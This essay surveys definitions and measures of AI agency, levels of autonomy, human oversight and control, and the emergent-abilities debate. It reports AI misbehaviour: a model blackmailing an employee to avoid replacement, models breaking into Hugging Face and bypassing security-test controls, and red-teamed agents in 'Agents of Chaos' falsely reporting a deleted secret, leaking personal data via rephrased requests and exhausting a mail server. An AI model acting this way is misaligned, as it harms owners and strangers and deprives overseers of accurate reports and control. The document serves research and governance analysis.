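One example of the test uses a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, choosing right gives a 0.30 chance and choosing left gives 0.70. If the mouse learns about the change and starts choosing left, it was choosing right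 because of what that choice led to. By repeating such experiments on every part of a system, researchers can work out which parts make decisions and which outcomes those decisions are meant to bring about.

A thermostat alone does not meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which is frozen and would need retraining to adapt. Under this definition, a reinforcement learning run is an agent from its first step, whatever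 kind of model it produces.

Language models complicate this because they can adapt without retraining. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what number to enter to order ten chairs, and mentions that the ordering software doubles every number. If the chatbot answers "five", it has responded to a change in what its answer will do. A strict reader could object that the chatbot's parameters, and so its rule for turning text into a reply, have not changed, but Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when told about a change, and the chatbot does something similar. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on their definition and notes that the conditions AI researchers set for agency are generally looser than those for human agency.

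What counts as an agent also depends on how finely someone models the system. A common reinforcement learning design has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor and critic are two agents with different goals in a detailed model of this design, but a single agent in a coarser model that is equally accurate.

### A score for goal-directedness

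In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. They objected that Kenton and colleagues require someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" but don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes those labels.

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a guess about what the system wants. It then asks how much better that guess predicts the system's choices than picking at random would:

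MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

- U is the utility function, the supposed goal written as a score for each outcome.
- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows it.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all the decisions.
- Pa_D is the information available when the system makes that decision.
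- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so 1/|dom(D)| is the probability that random choice gives to each one.
- Π_U is a set of model policies. For each level of success at U that is possible, it contains the most random policy that reaches that level, so it covers clumsy pursuit of the goal as well as perfect pursuit.
- π′ is one of those model policies, and "max" selects the one that predicts the system best.

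A simpler mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice between two directions gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its movements depend on the cheese just as reliably. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

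MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small simulated world where the system has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score was 2.4 when the system moved at random 10% of the time and 0.2 when it did so half the time. In a separate test with ideal policies, the score dropped from 37.8 to 16.8 when they enlarged the target from one square to three in each direction. More policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach the goal.

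A system can score higher without being a more impressive agent. Suppose a thermostat chooses between on and off once a minute, and only one choice is right each time. Over a day it can score 1,440 × 0.69, or nearly 1,000. A chess engine that makes 40 moves, with about 30 legal options each time, can score at most about 136 in a game. The measure adds up evidence of a goal, and the thermostat produces a little of it every minute. Comparing scores makes sense only for systems that face the same decisions.

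The score also depends on the choice of goal. If the goal can be any function of a system's own output, every system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal very little. For a coding system, a better goal would be something its text affects, such as whether the program works.

### Four properties

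Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, gave up on a single scale. They compared seven definitions from computer science and extracted four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy runs from complete dependence on a person's direction to acting with no oversight, and depends partly on permissions that designers set.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is.
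- Goal complexity runs from one simple aim to many competing subgoals, and at the top level to goals the system generates for itself.
- Generality is the range of different tasks the system can handle.

Their profiles show why a single ranking would mislead. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 in the same order when it can use tools. The car is more autonomous and acts directly on the physical world, but it can only drive.

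Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't count a system as an agent if it has no goal or can't affect its environment. These exclusions are narrow, because influencing people counts as affecting the environment. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for efficacy because its answers can change what users think and do. A thermostat should get 3, the same as Claude with tools, because their scheme gives that level to any system with a small effect on the physical world. They describe the efficacy levels as rough guides that need refining, and the thermostat's score supports this.

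### The five cases compared

The original papers discuss only some of the five cases, so most of these verdicts come from applying the definitions to new examples. The last column lists autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality in that order.

| Case | Do beliefs and goals predict it well? | Agent or device? | Does it adapt if its actions have different effects? | Goal-directedness score | Four levels |
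|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Near 50% | No, unless its designers count as part of it | High for temperature, but from very simple choices | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
| Chess engine | Yes | Agent | Only if it works from rules it receives as input | High for winning | 3, 1, 2, 1 (AlphaGo's levels) |
| Chatbot without tools | Partly | Depends on which goals the observer considers | Yes, if someone describes the change | Uninformative for its own text | 2, 2, 3, 3 (ChatGPT-3.5's levels) |
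| Coding system working for hours | Yes | Agent | Yes, if it can read about or observe the change | High for working code, but hard to compute | At least 3, 3, 4, 3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's levels with tools) |
| Group of coding systems | Yes, if they share an aim | Agent, if the observer treats the group as one system | Yes, and a shared goal makes it look like one agent | Adds up over every member's decisions | Depends on what counts as the system |

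Only the coding system passes every test, at least when it works alone. An observer can predict that it will try a different repair when the first one fails, and it can change its approach when an error message shows that a command no longer does what it used to. The chess engine also behaves like an agent, but a purely trained network would keep playing normal chess after the rules changed, because nothing in its input would indicate the change.

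The definitions differ most on whether the chatbot is an agent. It influences users and may adapt to the effects of its answers, but a short conversation gives an observer few chances to see whether it keeps pursuing a result when something gets in the way. A coding system runs into obstacles constantly, so an observer has many chances to see whether it persists.

In a group, it can also be unclear how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues tested their method on a human and a robot with the same goal, and it assigned all their decisions to one agent, which they regard as an error. But treating a group as one agent might be useful to someone trying to keep control of a thousand copies of a coding system, because stopping one copy wouldn't stop the rest from pursuing the shared goal. A group whose members each do only a narrow part of the work can also produce a result that no member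 is pursuing, and testing the members separately would miss it.

### Is there a sharp line?

Only Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a plain yes or no, and the answer can change depending on which variables are in the model and whether the designers are included. Orseau and colleagues' probability could separate agents from other systems if someone chose a cut-off such as 50%, but it measures how confident an observer should be that a system is an agent, not how much of an agent it is.

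*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes five minimum requirements for agency: a standing intent, perception of the system's situation, some way of judging what matters, selection among actions within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A partial version of each is enough, but it is unclear what counts as partial. Systems that meet the minimum can be agents to different degrees.

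*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring behaviour organised by a lasting internal state and by an objective that doesn't come entirely from the user or the surrounding software. A Venus flytrap can meet this standard, but an AI system might first have to learn through contact with the physical world. This may be a reasonable account of having a goal of one's own, but it is a poor guide to which systems need control. A flytrap threatens only insects, whereas a coding system with a company's passwords could do serious damage while pursuing a goal it was given.

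No sharp line separates tools from agents, even though a thermostat and a coding system need very different supervision. This makes it harder to test claims that a system suddenly became an agent. A fair comparison of two snapshots of a system requires the same tasks and the same scaffold.

Even then, the score may jump without a comparable change in the model. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different early choices lead them into different situations. Suppose Monday's snapshot asks the user a question and stops, while Thursday's guesses and works for three hours. Thursday's would look far more goal-directed, although a small change in how readily it guesses might explain the whole difference. To check, a developer could also start both snapshots from the middle of the same task.

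### The claim that language models only extend a plot

Some critics think that calling language models agents misdescribes them. Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, make the strongest case in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They argue that the usual fear of rogue AI contradicts itself because it requires a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet unable to notice that carrying out its order literally has become absurd.

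Archer and Suhendra accept that chess engines pursue a goal without questioning it, but only in a closed world, where the goal never changes and every situation is a legal position. In the real world, situations keep arising that no designer anticipated. A failure may be just an obstacle, or it may show that the plan no longer makes sense. People can step back and ask which it is, and by doing so they make the plan their own and become responsible for it. Archer and Suhendra see this ability as part of what it means to pursue a goal in the real world.

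Archer and Suhendra think language models lack it. They call the models "plot extenders" because a model continues whatever story its context has started and can't experience that story as having become absurd. Giving the model tools or a body doesn't change this by itself. So when a model from Anthropic blackmailed an employee to avoid replacement, or OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they think the cause was a limit on the models' general intelligence, not a will of their own. They still think such systems are risky.

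Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, take a similar view. They see a language model as a compressed version of everything people have written, and an agent as that material narrating itself and acting on the world. This explains some odd behaviour well. Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, which is roughly what one would expect if the model had taken on a familiar role. Shalizi and Farrell also describe an agent in the Hugging Face attack that apparently paused when it realised what it was part of, then rejoined after another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The pause looks like the reflection that Archer and Suhendra say is missing, but the agent seems to have rejoined because the message changed the story it was acting out.

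Archer and Suhendra's account of how language models work could be right without making the models much safer. The weak step in their argument is the claim that a system needs to question its plans to be highly capable in the real world. They observe that people often carry out other people's plans without thinking, and many such people have been both effective and harmful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a philosophical view that separates basic agency from the human ability to reflect on one's own desires. A dog can eat when it is hungry, or bite someone, without asking whether it should.

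*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduced 90 tasks to test models that operate a computer through its screen for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible. Some tasks included context that should have made the model reconsider, and others made requests that were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed the tendency at an average rate of 80.8%. The results were graded by other language models, which agreed with human graders 93.75% of the time.

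These results support Archer and Suhendra's claim that models often fail to question a plan, and they show that the models can still act on it. Shayegani and colleagues chose tasks designed to bring out the problem, so 80.8% isn't the rate in ordinary work, and developers have since released newer models. But the experiment separates persistence from reflection and showed risks even when the requests themselves were harmless.

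Archer and Suhendra could answer that a system like this will eventually fail when it meets something unexpected that persistence can't overcome. That may well limit what it can do, but the limit is not obviously low. Shalizi and Farrell, who share much of their scepticism, accept that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into other people's websites. Mathematics might count as a closed world, since a computer can check each proof. A stranger's website is harder to describe that way, and the break-in harms its owner whether or not the agent could have assessed if its plan made sense.

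The ability to reflect would change the danger a model poses without necessarily reducing it. A model that could recognise an absurd order might stop before doing harm, but if it could make plans its own, in Archer and Suhendra's sense, it could also decide that its developer's instructions no longer made sense.

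## Autonomy that is granted and autonomy that is taken

A coding system that can work alone all day will still stop before every command if its scaffold makes it wait for approval. This requirement changes what the system does unattended without changing its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore treats autonomy as a design decision and defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

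They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only program is a calculator has little agency, but it can have a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day, doing sums that nobody checks. An agent with a browser and many other programs may have more agency but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for advice.

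### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name five levels after what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's ability, they keep its model, its tools and the user's request the same at every level. The model can operate a computer through its screen, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

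At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. For example, the agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and completes lines of code while the user charts a dataset. It doesn't carry anything out until the user asks or agrees.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any time, for example if it starts inventing references.

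At level 3, the agent plans and does the work, and the user acts as a consultant. The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its sources look reliable. The user may no longer be able to edit the plan or take over directly, but can pause the agent and ask for changes. For example, if the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent rewrites the plan without the analysis.

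At level 4, the user is an approver who sees the agent's plan, but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it. The agent picks the datasets itself and returns to the user only when it can't continue alone or is about to take a step that needs permission, such as using an analysis program that requires the user's key. Before writing the report, it asks whether a casual document with bullet points will do, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

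At level 5 the agent turns the original request into a finished report, changing its plan whenever it meets an obstacle. The user is an observer who can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but can't give any other input.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for material so complex that a person's contributions would introduce mistakes, and for agents working in a closed environment where their actions can't affect anything outside.

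The step from level 4 to level 5 can also be smaller than it looks. Company thresholds often depend on whether a model can complete a task alone, such as earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one approval along the way would fail such a test, but if the user simply clicks "yes", it is about as risky as an agent that passes.

### Ability and permission

An older scale, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, names its levels after the AI's role. As Lassiter and Bent describe it, the lowest level with any AI is "AI as a tool", where a person fully controls the task and automates only mundane parts of it. The highest is "AI as an agent", which is fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues link these levels to general ability and suggest that higher ones become possible as ability grows. Feng and colleagues argue that a system need not move up the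 scale as it improves, since a powerful model can be useful at every level, including the lowest.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, go further and give each system two ratings. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, and they compare an AI agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to get a manager's approval. One rating, from C1 to C5, covers what the system can do. C1 might be a program that recognises patterns in images, and C5 a system that could run an entire operation by itself. The other rating, from A1 to A5, covers what the company allows:

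- A1: a person calls the agent for one small task at a time.
- A2: the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- A3: the agent carries out a series of steps under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other protection.
- A4: people set the goal and the limits, then leave the agent to work.
- A5: people set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them.

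The capability rating sets the highest permission a reviewer may consider. A reviewer who finds the risk unacceptable at that level moves down a level and assesses the risk again. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the application.

Suppose a C4 coding agent could update a company's records by itself. The reviewer would start at A4 and might reject that level because nobody would check individual changes. The agent would probably pass at A3 if it saved each change in a version history, since staff could restore the earlier version. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant, where nobody can undo the reaction. They expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

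*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses which of two branches the program takes, which function it runs, and whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

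These scales can give very different answers for one system. Take a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs but has to wait for a person to approve each one:

| Scale | What it rates | Rating for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Low, because it consults the user before every action |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the company allows | A3 |
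| Zheng and colleagues, ability | What the system can do | C4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls in the program | The highest level |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observed in 2025 that the field had no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. A reader therefore learns very little from an unexplained claim that an agent is "level 4".

### How a system can exceed its level

A permission level describes what people intend to allow. A system takes autonomy when it acts without direction or approval in ways the people responsible for it did not mean to allow, which can happen without anything like rebellion.

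An agent's access is often broader than its instructions. A developer might tell an agent to ask before deleting files but run it from an account that can delete anything. The rule then holds only if the model obeys it. If the account could not delete files, the model would have to bypass that restriction to delete them, much as OpenAI's models bypassed the controls around a security test in July 2026.

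Autonomy can also grow because people stop paying attention. An approver who clicks "yes" forty times without reading has moved the agent close to level 5 without any change to the settings. Feng and colleagues ask how developers could detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades a tired user to approve riskier actions. Their definition of a user leaves another gap because it includes other AI systems. An agent could therefore be at level 1, where an operator directs every step, with no person involved.

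"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. To measure the level, testers would first give the agent a task without help, then gradually add help until it reached a set score. An agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5.

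Such a test shows how much help an agent needs. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent will ask for permission when it could succeed without asking, which is the behaviour that matters for autonomy taken against people's wishes. The risk also grows with the gap between Zheng and colleagues' two ratings. If a C5 system works at A1, a failure of the limit keeping it there could allow a lot that the limit had prevented.

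### Four conditions for managing a system

Whether people are managing a system depends on more than its official level. Here, people manage a system if they know what it is doing, can predict its limits, can correct it and can stop it. Oversight covers knowing and predicting, and control covers correcting and stopping. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a similar distinction, in which oversight means monitoring someone else's activity and control includes the power to constrain or end it.

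People lose track of what a system is doing when it keeps no record, when it produces more records than anyone reads, or when its reports are false. False reports are the worst of these, because people base further decisions on them. The problem gets harder as a model's time horizon (the length of task it can usually complete) grows, because the model can do more between checks.

An owner can know how often a system succeeds without being able to predict where it will fail. Suppose one agent handles 90% of invoices correctly and always fails on those in foreign currencies. Its owner can send those invoices to a person. Another agent also handles 90% correctly but fails on a random tenth, so somebody has to check all of them. A paper on this problem by the researchers Narayanan and Kapoor and a colleague proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability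 has lagged behind (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Correction fails if the system ignores an instruction, acknowledges it but carries on as before, or receives it too late. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, an essay on AI systems that carry out tasks, proposes that designers preserve chances to pause, interrupt and roll back an action before the harm becomes permanent. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, by contrast, the user can't correct the agent even when everything works as intended.

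Stopping an agent can fail because the off-switch doesn't work, because it ends one process while others continue, or because nobody uses it. A person uses the switch only after noticing a problem, so stopping depends on knowledge. In a rogue deployment, where agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, the lack of knowledge could cause the other conditions to fail too.

### Agents of Chaos

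*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can meet some of the conditions without meeting others. For the experiment, twenty AI researchers were invited to spend two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a language model to stored notes, a command line, a schedule and messaging services. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

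Every agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. These permissions let the agents run any command and edit the files containing their own instructions.

In the best-known case, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. She then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no command for deleting emails, so it considered other options, including resetting its whole email setup. She approved the reset twice and Ash carried it out, losing access to its own mail. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the mail software himself. Ash could have suggested that she change the password instead.

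The agents did other things their owners would not have wanted:

- Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number that was in an email. When the researcher asked for the email's full text instead, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details.
- Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, followed by the text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
- Asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no end point and announced that the setup was complete.
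- Doug and Mira accepted large attachments from a stranger until, after ten emails of about 10 megabytes each, the mail server stopped working. They didn't warn their owner about the growing load.

Another researcher told Ash and Flux to keep responding to each other. They continued for at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. They also invented their own project, a set of rules for coordinating with each other, and Flux created a scheduled task to keep checking for messages.

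Shapira and colleagues explain these failures using a scale from Mirsky. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands control back to a person before causing trouble. Getting stuck and waiting doesn't count as handing back control, because the agent has to notice the limit in advance. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the OpenClaw agents took actions suited to level 4 with a level 2 understanding.

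However, the agents made little use of the autonomy they were granted. OpenClaw let them schedule their own work, so they could have pursued a goal over several days, but they hardly ever did so without explicit instructions. They usually asked for detailed guidance instead, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but Shapira and colleagues saw the same pattern after fixing their setup.

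Almost everything the agents did was within the access their owners had given them. They took autonomy in that their owners didn't intend these actions, but they rarely had to get past a barrier. Stricter permissions would have prevented the email reset, but would have helped less with Jarvis, which needed to read its owner's email to do its job.

### Which conditions failed

People's knowledge of the agents was often wrong. Ash's report about the password was false, and Doug and Mira's owner learned about the storage problem from an experimenter. The agents' behavior was also hard to predict. One agent withheld a number when someone asked for it by name but released it as part of a longer text, which few owners would expect. The agents also withstood some elaborate attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to forge the sender of an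 email. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded.

Correction failed in an unusual way because Ash accepted it from strangers as well as from its owner. The agent had no reliable way to tell whose instructions should count. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them rejected every apology and demanded a larger concession. Ash removed the names from its notes, showed him what it had deleted and finally agreed to leave the chat server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but then responded to the next person who wrote. When its owner said it belonged on the server, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

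In one case, an owner had full power to stop the system but misunderstood what it was doing. The owner saw agents exchanging messages in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and shut down one of them, Flux. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

People sometimes failed to know what the agents were doing, to predict what they would do, and to correct them, but they could still end the experiment whenever they liked. The agents ran on machines their owners controlled and showed no sign of a sustained effort to hide anything. Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities in early software and didn't measure how common they were, so an owner can't use the study to estimate how often to expect a false report. The study does show that people can have a working off-switch and still manage an agent poorly in every other respect. If a more capable system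 concealed its activity, people's lack of knowledge could lead to the other failures, because they would be predicting its behaviour from false records and would have no reason to correct or stop it.

### The case that AI remains a tool

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI as a tool. They believe that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products and organisations must then change how they work. As this happens, they expect people to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI.

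"Tool" here describes the relationship between a technology and society. An agent that sends emails on its own could still be a tool in this sense, provided that the organisation using it stays in charge. Evidence that AI systems act by themselves therefore doesn't refute the argument, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept such evidence. In May 2026, they and three colleagues reviewed Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Writing in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they concluded that the announcement added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

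The same review shows that a claim of autonomy can hide a lot of human management. Google had described the work as the result of a single prompt, but that prompt was many thousands of lines long. The company had added protections against cheating after an earlier run went wrong. It also didn't define what counted as human intervention, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had approved a step or restarted an agent by hand.

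The position has since become explicitly conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a conference talk from July, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were founding a research organisation partly to measure progress towards such a discontinuity. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and want society to prepare several defences, including alignment and resilience. They consider resilience the most neglected and think it should become central.

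Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in control of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from gradual impacts to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their newsletter that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. The delays that protect the wider economy don't apply to a developer's own staff either. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Mythos Preview in their daily work six weeks before the company announced access for anyone else.

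Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, argues for the word "tool" on different grounds. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had called AI an agent that could take power away from people. She rejects the idea that AI is a competitor. She also rejects the idea that it is a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners who can both bear moral responsibility. An agent in her sense acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own behaviour and reflects on itself. She thinks machines can't currently do these things. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she argues that what people call a machine's agency is really the power of whoever designs and controls it.

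This is a useful warning against blaming a model for a company's decision. But Margaryan defines "agent" more strictly than most people in the control debate do, and a system can escape human control without meeting her definition. Denying that machines have intentions doesn't achieve her aim of keeping AI firmly under human control.

Her principle also leaves open which person is responsible. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, as Margaryan would, but they couldn't settle who was to blame for Ash's email reset. The researcher had asked for it, and the owner hadn't restricted access. OpenClaw's developers had made unrestricted commands possible, and the model's maker had trained a system that gave in to pressure.

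### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues agree that people should stay in control, but they think this requires a limit on what developers build. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, then considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, accuracy, fairness and safety.

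They found that for some values, benefits and risks grow together as autonomy increases. For example, an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful but also more likely to replace someone's job. They concluded that the risks to privacy, safety and security simply grow. An agent with access to a bank account can buy things for its owner but also empty the account. Actions that look safe one at a time may combine into something harmful, and an agent that operates a computer as a person would may not set off any alarms. Mistakes also compound when nobody checks the steps in between.

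Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations. The alarm ended when people compared different warning systems and found that they disagreed. Mitchell and colleagues support semi-autonomous agents that preserve people's ability to say "no" at such moments.

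The paper gives reasons to expect more risk from more autonomy, but it doesn't measure harm at each level. Its claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to defend. Branwen argues that a person who must approve each step eventually causes most of the delay, and Feng and colleagues describe cases in which a user's involvement could make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that faster or better results don't justify giving up the power to refuse, at least where a mistake could kill people.

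A bigger difficulty is that the proposal is unclear about which systems it would forbid. Their table of levels classes an agent as fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code, which ordinary coding agents do. Their written definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", so it would allow a coding agent inside a sandbox. They argue that developers can block dangerous connections at the lower levels because they control the code, and lose that protection once an agent writes its own. But a network barrier, if it holds, can block connections from new code as well as old.

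Under the written definition, an agent that a developer built as a permitted one could become forbidden if it wrote code that got past its constraints, even if nobody had decided to grant it more autonomy. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's models broke into about 17 months later.

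## Do abilities appear suddenly during training and scaling?

An agent can exceed the autonomy its owner intended only if it has the ability to do so. People who fear that this could happen abruptly assume that such abilities can appear with little warning, which researchers have debated since 2022. The early debate relied on comparisons between separate models of different sizes, which revealed little about any single training run. Later studies have followed individual runs from one snapshot to the next.

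### Jumps between small models and large ones

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected published results from five families of language models and plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. On eight tasks, small models scored no better than chance, while models past a certain size scored well above it.

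One of the tests covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, followed a similar pattern. Some training methods also worked only on large models. For example, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only much larger ones.

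Experts can mistake a model's failure for a permanent one. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design.

These curves compare finished models, and each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by ten. The models on either side of a steep rise may therefore have taken vastly different amounts of computation to train. The rise shows that developers can be surprised by their next model, but not that the ability appeared suddenly while that model was training.

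### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their explanation starts with the loss, which is the average penalty for predicting the next token. Suppose it falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is then e^−loss. If an answer has L tokens and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly:

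accuracy ≈ (e^−loss)^L

Suppose a model must produce a five-token answer, and its loss per token halves three times, from 0.8 to 0.1. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.8 to 1.6, 0.9 and then 0.5, while the share of perfect answers rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and then 61%. Someone who counts only perfect answers sees almost no ability at first and then rapid progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing marking, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same answers improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were sometimes exactly right, more often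 than chance would explain. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought the scoring method explained the jumps only partly, at best, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

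Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. Suppose a question has two options, and successive models give the right one a probability of 0.3, 0.4, 0.49 and 0.51. Their marks are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls without a jump, from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, its apparent jumps disappeared. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the cases.

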